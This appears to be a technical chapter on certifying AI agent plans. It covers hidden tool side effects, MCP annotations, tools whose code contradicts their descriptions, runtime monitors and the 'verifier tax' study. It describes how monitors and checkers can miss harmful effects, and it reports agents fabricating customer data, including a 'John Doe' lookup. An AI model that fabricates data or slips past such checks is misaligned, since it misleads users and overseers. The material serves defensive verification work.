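A proof about all refinements of a hierarchical plan does not cover actions that no refinement includes. Shi and colleagues found a database tool described as running queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code executes any SQL statement and makes the changes permanent. Suppose the only database step in a hierarchy is "look up a salary". An agent with this tool can also delete every salary, which no refinement includes. The boundary of a test environment can fail in a similar way. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations.

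These categories overlap, and the mirrored folder fits three of them. The deletion's description omits its effect on B, the model has no fact for where the copy is, and the program that deletes the copy is another actor. Each category has its own repair, so the designer can change the deletion's description, add a fact about the copy's location, or add the sync program's actions to ENV.

### How a missing fact makes predictions depend on history

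The sync program only removes copies in the cloud folder, so a copy on the disk survives Tidy. Both ways of backing up lead to the model state {O, B}, but deleting the original then leads to {B} if the copy is on the disk and to { } if it is in the cloud folder. No single prediction for the deletion from {O, B} is therefore right in both cases.

Srivastava and colleagues analyse this problem with a robot that picks up a block and places it somewhere else. Placing the block moves it only if it is in the gripper. If a designer simplifies the model by dropping the fact "the block is in the gripper", the most accurate description of "place" is that the block may move to the new location or stay where it was. Applying the simplified descriptions of "pick up" and "place" in sequence therefore gives two possible results, even though the real sequence always moves the block.

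They call a simplified model *Markovian* if this never happens. For a sequence of actions p, let [p](s) be the set of model states in which p can end, starting from any real situation that s describes. The model is Markovian if, for every sequence a₁, …, aₖ, applying [a₁], …, [aₖ] one after another from s gives exactly [a₁ … aₖ](s).

Applying the descriptions separately can only add states to the result, so a non-Markovian model can still support a certificate if each action's description covers every situation that the model state stands for. However, using such a model may lead to more false alarms.

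Srivastava and colleagues give a rule for dropping a fact without losing this coverage. If an effect depends on the dropped fact, the new description must allow for the effect both occurring and not occurring. Let M mean that the copy is in the mirrored folder. The accurate description of the deletion is "delete O, and if M is true, delete B". Dropping M by this rule gives "delete O and possibly delete B", which is a correct over-approximation. The false certificate came from the description "delete O", which drops both M and the deletion of B.

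They also prove that a model stays Markovian if the designer keeps every fact on which an action's precondition or an effect's condition depends. Each action then has a single predictable result. M is such a fact, so the designer should keep it.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper also gives an exact condition. When the simplified model predicts that an action in some state may have a certain result, the *non-Markovian residue* is the set of real situations that fit the state but from which the action cannot lead to that result. The model fails to be Markovian exactly when some sequence of actions, starting from all the situations that one model state describes, ends only in such a residue. For example, without M, the model predicts that deleting the original from {O, B} may lead to { }. This cannot happen if the copy is on the disk, and copying to the disk always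 leads to such a situation.

However, these results describe what a designer loses by simplifying an accurate model. A designer who does not know about the sync program has no fact M to keep or drop, and so cannot use the theorems to detect the omission.

### When a side effect is harmless

Nearly every tool call changes something that its description leaves out, such as a log or the time of last access. A certificate remains valid if the side effect does not change anything that the unsafe set, a precondition or a later effect depends on.

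For a plan of primitive steps a₁, …, aₙ, a checker can find the relevant facts by working backwards. Let Rₙ contain the facts that define the unsafe set. Then

Rᵢ₋₁ = Rᵢ ∪ the facts in aᵢ's precondition ∪ the facts on which aᵢ's effects on Rᵢ depend.

If the tool that carries out step i also changes some facts outside Rᵢ, those changes do not affect the relevant facts during the rest of the plan. Later preconditions evaluate the same way, later effects on relevant facts are the same, and the run enters an unsafe state only if it would have done so without those changes. For a high-level plan, the checker has to collect the relevant facts from all refinements.

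In the original backup model, the only relevant facts at every step are O and B, so an extra log entry makes no difference. With the mirrored folder, the deletion's effect on B depends on M, so M is also relevant after the copying step. A copying tool that silently turned on mirroring for the folder would therefore be harmful, even if it left both files unchanged.

Whether a side effect is harmless depends on the plan and on the rule. Shi and colleagues describe a tool that looks up the weather but also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends an analytics report. None of this affects [Backup, Tidy], but it would violate a rule that the user's whereabouts must stay private. Another of their tools returns the text of a document and leaves an intermediate file behind on each call. One such file hardly matters, but thousands could fill the disk, and then copying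 to it would fail.

A side effect on a relevant fact can be harmless too, if the description happens to allow it. If gzip became a third refinement of Backup, the rough description of Backup would still hold, but the more precise one, "add B", would not. A designer who replaces the rough description with the precise one gets fewer false alarms but loses this protection against unmodelled side effects.

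### Recomputing the plan with a wider model

The obvious repair for the mirrored folder is to let Tidy change B. The new description is "possibly delete O, possibly delete B". Backup still leads from {O} to {O, B}, so the checker now gets

REACH+({O}, [Backup, Tidy]) = {{O, B}, {O}, {B}, { }}.

This set contains the unsafe state { }, so the certificate no longer holds. If the designer only suspects that the folder mirrors deletions, the verdict is "unknown". If the designer has confirmed it, { } also belongs in REACH− and the verdict is "unsafe".

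The wider model protects users with a mirrored folder, but the checker now also rejects the plan for users whose backups go only to an ordinary disk, where the plan is safe. Any widening has this drawback. If every action could change every fact, the checker would raise an alarm about every plan. In an earlier version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot that empties a dishwasher. If the model leaves out the arm's path and speed but allows for everything they might cause, the planner has to consider broken dishes all over the kitchen each time the arm moves.

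Adding M to the model covers the side effect without rejecting every backup. Copying to the disk now adds B, copying to the cloud adds B and M, and deleting the original also deletes B and M if M is true. The four complete refinements give these results:

| Backup | Tidy keeps the original | Tidy deletes the original |
|---|---|---|
| To the disk | {O, B} | {B} |
| To the cloud | {O, B, M} | { } |

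The checker can report which combination loses the file. If the designer removes the cloud refinement, only the first row remains and the plan regains its certificate. Modelling the side effect adds a fact, which doubles the number of possible states from four to eight, and requires finding out how the folder behaves.

Srivastava and colleagues propose a compromise for effects that take too much computation to work out in advance. When a robot puts down a block, it may obstruct its own access to other blocks, and which ones depends on detailed geometry. Their description of the action includes the entry +{obstructs}, which means that the action may add some facts about obstruction. A planner can work with the rest of the description and call a separate geometry program when it needs the exact effects. A file checker could treat B the same way after a deletion and look up the sync settings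 only if the verdict depends on them.

### Planning with an incomplete action model

A designer often knows where a description might be wrong without knowing whether it is. Srivastava and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from their own and cite Nguyen and Kambhampati's *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (2014).

We can represent such doubts by marking entries in an action's lists as open. Each way of settling all the open entries is a *completion*, and k open entries give 2ᵏ completions. The backup example may have one open entry, "deleting the original also deletes the copy", and therefore two completions. [Backup, Tidy] is safe in one but can lose the file in the other.

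If a checker treats every open entry as a possible effect, a single computation of REACH+ covers all the completions, so a "safe" verdict holds whichever completion is true. But the method can be too cautious, because it allows an effect to occur on one call and not on the next, even though each open entry has one fixed answer, which is still unknown.

The difference matters if the agent can run a test. Suppose it creates a dummy file, copies it to the backup folder, deletes the original, waits for the sync program to run and finds that the copy is still there. This rules out the completion in which deletions remove copies, so the agent can go ahead with the real file. This conclusion assumes that the sync program treats all files alike, which is false if the program has special rules for some file types.

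Probabilities can help a planner choose between plans when none is safe in every completion. If a plan depends on ten open entries, and each independently has a 5% chance of having a harmful effect, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This estimate is not a certificate, which has to hold in every completion. Neither method helps with an effect that nobody suspected, because the designer would not have marked it as open.

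### What tools declare about their effects

Since March 2025, MCP has given developers a standard way to declare a tool's side effects by attaching *annotations*, four of which take yes-or-no values (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An omitted value generally defaults to the more dangerous possibility.

| Annotation | Default | What the opposite value would tell a checker, if true |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | false | The tool changes nothing, so REACH+(s, a) = {s} |
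| destructiveHint | true | The tool only adds things |
| idempotentHint | false | Repeating the same call has no further effect |
| openWorldHint | true | The tool does not interact with outside systems |

All four are only hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns that they may not describe the tool faithfully. It adds that applications should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. A cautious checker should ignore such a server's annotations and assume the defaults.

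Even an accurate annotation describes little of what a tool does. Setting destructiveHint to true indicates that a tool may delete something, but not what. The tool in Tidy could be annotated correctly, and the checker would still have no information about whether deleting O affects B. Only readOnlyHint comes close to fully describing a tool's effects.

The share of tools with annotations depends heavily on the sample. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry, of which 26.0% had no annotations. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 of 1,856 tools used the annotations field, so more than 80% had none.

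Many of the annotations in the census may not reflect a deliberate choice. The same combination of the four values appeared on 39.9% of the tools. On 52.8%, the developer had set destructiveHint even though the tool was marked read-only, which makes that hint meaningless. Excluding one dominant publisher lowers this share to 26.0%. The researchers recorded only what the tools declare and did not call any of them.

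In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' annotations with their code. They sampled tools from the official registry and identified 269 that can do serious damage, for example by irreversibly deleting data or moving money. They then paired these tools with 25 applications and considered what would happen if every application asked the user before calling any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairs, the call would still go ahead without approval, because the tool is wrongly annotated as harmless and has no confirmation step of its own. Across a larger set of 41 applications and developer kits, the figure rises to at least 10.6% when tools that their search program had missed are included.

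The same calculation shows that assuming the worst about tools without annotations would interrupt users more often. Among tools that the search program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. This is the same trade-off between coverage and false alarms, except that a false alarm here leads to an interruption instead of a rejected plan.

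Language models did most of the labelling in this study. Two people rechecked a sample. They were sure whether the tool was destructive in 56 cases, and they agreed with the models in 51 of them. In the other five, the models had labelled a reversible or harmless action as destructive. The study may therefore overstate how dangerous some of the wrongly annotated tools are.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

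Annotations cover only four properties. A checker's contracts are more likely to come from a tool's written description, as in SOTERIA. Shi and colleagues measured how reliable such descriptions are. They define a tool as inconsistent if its functions differ from those it claims, or if

Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

where Ψ_act is the set of effects that the code has on its environment and Ψ_claim is the set that the description discloses. This second part closely resembles a failure of the transfer condition. An effect that the description discloses but that never occurs does not count, just as an extra state does not invalidate REACH+.

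Their program, DCIChecker, collects a tool's code and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It asks a language model whether the tool's description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third query to decide. Shi and colleagues use both questions because the wording biases the model. On a test set of 400 real tools, the program found only 47% of the inconsistent tools using the first question alone, while using the second it found all of them but also flagged many consistent ones.

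DCIChecker flagged 1,907 (9.93%) of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common problem, found in 35.4% of the flagged tools, was a description that included behavior the code doesn't implement. If a checker treats that behavior as a guaranteed effect, as with the order that supposedly has the user's approval, the certificate can fail even without a hidden side effect.

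Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about 470 of the flagged tools (24.8%). Another 2,170 tools had no description. Among the tools that DCIChecker could assess, about 2.8% had an undeclared side effect as their main problem. A plan that used ten different tools would have about a 25% chance of including at least one such tool if they were spread at random. They probably are not, since 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of all inconsistent tools. Many of the side effects would also be harmless to a given plan.

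The true number of inconsistent tools may be higher than reported. To estimate DCIChecker's accuracy, people checked 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. They found 8 false positives and 5 missed cases, from which Shi and colleagues calculate that it detects 97% of inconsistent tools. But in the full data it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If it missed 5 in every 200 of the tools it passed, it missed about 380 in total. Inconsistent tools would then make up about 13% of those it assessed instead of 11%, and its detection rate would be about 83%. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only five missed cases.

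DCIChecker also examines only one tool at a time. The code of the deletion tool in Tidy deletes one file, which matches its description, and a separate sync program removes the copy. DCIChecker would find no inconsistency in the tool, but the certificate for [Backup, Tidy] would still be false.

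## Checking the model's assumptions during execution

Inspecting tools one at a time would not have revealed the sync program that mirrors deletions. But the agent can observe what each action did, and a monitor can compare the result with the model's prediction. Permissions and similar controls can also prevent some departures from the model.

### The checking loop

Suppose the checker has certified a plan, and the agent can observe every fact in the model. For each primitive action a, a runtime check works as follows:

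1. Observe the current state o and check that it satisfies the action's precondition.
2. Compute the predicted set REACH+(o, a).
3. Execute the action and observe the new state o′.
4. If o′ is in the predicted set, continue with the next action.
5. Otherwise stop, or correct the model and verify the rest of the plan again from o′.

The prediction in step 2 starts from the last observed state, so it is often narrower than the sets the checker computed before the run. With the rough description of Backup, the state may be {B} or {O, B} both after Backup and after Tidy. Suppose the agent observes {B} after Backup and {O, B} after Tidy. Both observations fit the sets from the certificate, so the certificate still applies. But Tidy never creates an original, so REACH+({B}, Tidy) is {{B}}, and step 4 shows that something else restored the file.

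Observation can also resolve a verdict that was "unknown" before the run. If Backup only *may* make a copy, the checker cannot certify [Backup, Tidy] in advance. The agent can still run Backup alone, because neither {O} nor {O, B} is unsafe. If the agent then observes {O, B}, the checker can certify Tidy from that state. If the agent observes {O}, it stops. Stopping halfway is harmless here, but it may not be for an agent that has cancelled one flight and then can't book another.

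Verifying again after a failed comparison is harder, because the observation has shown that the model is wrong. If Tidy removed a copy that it was supposed to leave alone, a new proof that uses the same description of Tidy is of little use, so the designer first has to widen the description. In SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, the monitor takes the strictest option and aborts the run if a tool's result violates its postcondition, since the proof about the plan relied on that contract.

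### Deriving the test from a verified model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how a theorem prover can derive the comparison in step 4 from a verified model. They study systems in which software controls a physical process, and their running example is a water tank. The tank contains x litres and holds at most m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, which is positive when water enters and negative when it leaves. The model allows any flow with

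−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

The upper limit keeps the tank from overflowing before the next measurement. The prover shows in advance that if 0 ≤ x ≤ m holds at the start, it always holds.

A real tank may have a faulty valve, which the proof does not cover. The obvious runtime check is whether 0 ≤ x ≤ m still holds, but Mitsch and Platzer reject it because it fails only once the tank has overflowed. Their test instead compares consecutive measurements and determines whether some run of the model leads from one to the next. Let x be the old level, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the new level, the flow and the elapsed time. The condition to test is

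⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺),

where α is one round of control and water flow, and ⟨α⟩ means that at least one run of α ends in a state where the formula in brackets is true. The prover simplifies this condition in three steps:

- It replaces the controller's choice with "there is a flow f between −1 and (m − x) / ε".
- It solves the differential equation for the water level, which gives x + fT after T seconds, for some T between 0 and ε.
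- It fills in the two unknowns from the measurements, because f must equal f⁺ and T must equal t⁺.

Only arithmetic on measured values remains:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x) / ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 6 litres, and the controller lets in half a litre per second for two seconds. The model predicts 7 litres. A reading of 7.4 fails the test while the tank is still far from overflowing, so there is time to react. The test also takes little computation, because all the theorem proving happens beforehand and the monitor only inserts numbers into the formula.

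### What passing the test proves

If the starting state satisfies the model's assumptions and every consecutive pair of measurements passes, then every measured state is safe. Each passing pair corresponds to a run of the model. These runs join end to end into one run from the start to the present, and the offline proof covers all such runs. In the words of *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, the observed state "inherits the safety proof". The monitor finds matches in the model only for the real steps that occurred, whereas the transfer condition requires a match for every possible real step.

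Passing this check therefore does not guarantee that the next step will be safe. Mitsch and Platzer add two tests that run before the controller's command takes effect. A *controller monitor* checks whether the model allows the command and, if not, substitutes an action already proved safe. A *prediction monitor* checks that the system will stay safe until the next measurement even if the real process deviates from the model by up to an assumed limit. When the 10-litre tank contains 9 litres, the model allows an inflow of 0.5 litres per second for two seconds, which would exactly fill the tank. If the true flow could be 0.1 litres per second higher, the level could reach 10.2 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects the command.

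This guarantee depends on the limit being correct. Mitsch and Platzer note that no controller can guarantee safety without a limit on how far the real system can deviate between measurements. Their monitor would still detect a deviation at the next measurement, but perhaps too late.

The equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is also too strict for real instruments, since a slight sensor error would make the test fail. The designer can add sensor error, clock drift and variations in flow to the model, prove it safe again, and derive a more tolerant test. The controller must then leave a larger margin below the top of the tank. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops this approach for monitors that receive sensor readings instead of the true state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable controller and tested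 the result on a robot. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment fits the model, which the monitors check during the run.

### Which facts the monitor has to read

The same derivation works for Tidy. Tidy either leaves O alone or makes it false, and it never changes B, so the test is

(O⁺ = O or O⁺ is false) and B⁺ = B.

The condition on B comes from the frame assumption and is easy to leave out. The basic version of ModelPlex tests only the variables that the model changes and assumes the others stay constant. If α is Tidy alone, that version checks O but not B, so it accepts the mirrored deletion. Mitsch and Platzer let the designer add unchanged variables to the test, and for Tidy the designer must add B. The monitor can ignore a variable such as the water temperature, which affects neither the model's behaviour nor the safety condition.

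With B included, the test fails after the mirrored deletion because B has changed from true to false, but by then the user has lost the file. A tank fills gradually, so there is some warning, whereas a single deletion leads from two versions of the file to none. If the sync runs hourly, a check immediately after Tidy still passes. A prediction monitor would have blocked the deletion only if the designer had listed "the copy may disappear too" among the possible deviations.

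The monitor also needs an independent way to observe B. SOTERIA's monitor checks the values that tools return. A deletion tool can truthfully return "original deleted", which satisfies its contract but contains no information about the cloud folder. To detect the loss, the agent would need a separate call that opens the copy and verifies it.

### Enforcing the frame assumption

The designer can make it impossible for Tidy to change the copy, or keep a way to undo any change, instead of checking afterwards that Tidy left the copy alone. Four common controls do this.

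| Control | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Programs without the right to change protected data cannot change it | Programs that do have the right, and effects on unprotected data |
| Isolated environment | Actions inside it cannot change anything outside | Programs and data that exist only outside, and any connection left open |
| Snapshot | The user can restore the data as it was at a known time | Later edits, and effects outside the stored data, such as a sent email |
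| Reversible transaction | The agent can undo every change the transaction manages until it commits | Changes made by other systems, and everything after the commit |

Each guarantee depends on the control working and being configured correctly. That is still a smaller assumption than trusting every tool's description, because one storage system can enforce the same limit on many tools.

**Permissions.** If nothing can delete the copy, deleting the original leads from {O, B} to {B}, as the model predicted, and the certificate for [Backup, Tidy] holds again. The protection has to cover the sync program as well as the agent. Restricting only the agent's account may not do this, because sync programs often run under the user's own account. Marking the copy as read-only may not be enough either. On Linux, a program can delete a read-only file from a folder it can write to, because the right to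 delete a file normally depends on the folder's permissions. Some cloud storage services offer a retention lock, which blocks all deletions until a set date.

**Isolated environments.** A designer might rehearse the plan in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. If the container has no sync program, the rehearsal ends in {B} and the plan appears safe, but the real run ends in { }. Repeating the rehearsal would not help, because the program would still be missing. A useful rehearsal needs the same sync program with the same settings, connected to a dummy account. The designer could also do the real run in a container with no access to the backup folder, so that the agent cannot delete the copy directly. But the user wants Tidy to change the real documents folder, and as soon as it does, the sync program removes the copy.

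**Snapshots.** A snapshot taken before the plan starts adds a third version of the file. The mirrored deletion still removes the other two, but the user can restore the original as it was when the plan began. The snapshot must be stored where neither the agent nor the sync program can delete it. It also doesn't alert anyone to the loss, so someone has to notice it before the storage system discards old snapshots.

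**Reversible transactions.** Tidy can move the original to a holding folder that the sync program ignores, and delete it permanently only after a check. The sync program removes the copy because the file has left the documents folder. The agent must wait for the next sync to finish before it checks for the copy. When it finds the copy missing, it moves the original back, which leaves the user in {O}. After a permanent deletion, the same check would come too late. An email can't be reversed this way once the recipient has received it.

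### The verifier tax

Blocking an unsafe action prevents its effects but leaves the task unfinished. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents complete a task both correctly and safely when a verifier can block their tool calls. They used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written policies.

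They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the plain arrangement, the agent's calls ran immediately. In the other two, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and only one of these verifiers had the policy rules in its instructions. After a rejection, the agent could revise its call, but the third attempt in a turn ran even if the verifier rejected it. Each task was run three times, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

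An audit program then searched the logs for violations. "Safe success" in the table means that the agent completed the task without any.

| Model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | All successes, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
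| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant calls, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in every setting except GLM-4-9B with the simpler verifier on the airline tasks, where it reached 5.3%. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

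Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe completion. They describe the finding in their summary table as enforcement reducing safe success, which the original results do not show. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and blocking actions did not raise it much.

Sah and colleagues attribute the low figures to agents that cannot find a compliant alternative after a rejection, but their breakdown only partly supports this. Conversations with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with neither. The rate was lower for conversations with only tool errors (13.1%) and lowest for those with both (7.7%). These figures include unsafe successes, so they don't show how often an agent recovered safely.

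Fabricated data was a bigger problem, which the audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this. Under its printed instructions, the verifier must approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, so it might well have approved this call too. The 94% figure therefore probably covers a narrower class of violations than the audit does. Sah and colleagues propose using an ordinary program, rather than a language model's judgement, to reject any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session.

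Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as "very low" because it comes from a single, unreplicated study on one benchmark. They cite two later benchmarks with a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. In one of these, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap substantially. Larger models may also recover better than the two that Sah and colleagues tested.

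A system that blocks a call can also offer the agent a safe alternative. Agent-C, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, constrains the model as it writes a tool call so that the call complies. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

He and colleagues use a plan verified in advance. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way forward in SOTERIA's flowchart of the remaining steps, and falls back on its own reasoning only if it finds none. He and colleagues list this guidance as an advantage of verified plans over runtime monitoring alone. The plan is a good guide when the agent has strayed from it, but a poor one when a tool has behaved differently from its contract, because the remaining branches may depend on the same false description.
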